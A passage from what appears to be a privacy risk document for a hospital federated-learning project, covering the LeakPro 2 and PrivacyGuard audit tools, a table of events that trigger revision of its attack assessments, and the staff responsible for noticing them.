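A second phase of LeakPro runs until November 2027. AI Sweden's *LeakPro 2 expands successful AI privacy assessment tool* (2026) says that this phase will add language models and measure how much harm a leak would do, such as whether it exposes one record or a whole database, and that the results should feed into the data protection impact assessments that European law requires for risky processing. IMY's seat in the reference group does not mean it endorses any test result. Several members of the LeakPro team also wrote the reassuring inversion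 study by Valadi and colleagues. Since the code is open, the hospitals can ask someone outside the team to run it.

*PrivacyGuard* (2025) describes a toolkit that converts attack results into an ε. One of its methods reports the upper end of a confidence interval, which is a cautious figure for planning but can't prove that a guarantee has failed. NIST lists other open tools, including research code for membership inference in federated learning and for reconstruction from gradients.

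### When to revise the document

| Event | What to reopen |
|---|---|
| A hospital joins or leaves | The noise shares, the collusion exclusion and the poisoning drill. With five hospitals, each share rises from 3.16$C$ to 3.54$C$. |
| A new image model, image size or normalisation setting | The inversion attempt and the membership audit |
| Training that changes the image model as well as the classifier | Everything, including the upload limit |
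| Another 50 rounds on the same patients | The guarantee, since ε rises from 4.4 to 6.6 |
| A new form of release, or a new use in the clinic | The researcher's row, and the severity of every poisoning entry |
| A newly published attack | Every row whose adversary could use it, after a trial in rehearsal |
| A security notice or a software update | The noise test and the wrong-model test |
| A new cloud host, or a new owner of the company | The rows for the employee, the server and the release process |
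| A failed test or a real incident | Every row that relies on the same control |

Someone must be responsible for noticing each event. Mr Brandt reads the security notices and new attack papers every month, and Ms Keller hears about new members and release requests before anyone signs off on them. Either of them can stop the next night's round until each remaining risk in the revised document has an owner's signature.
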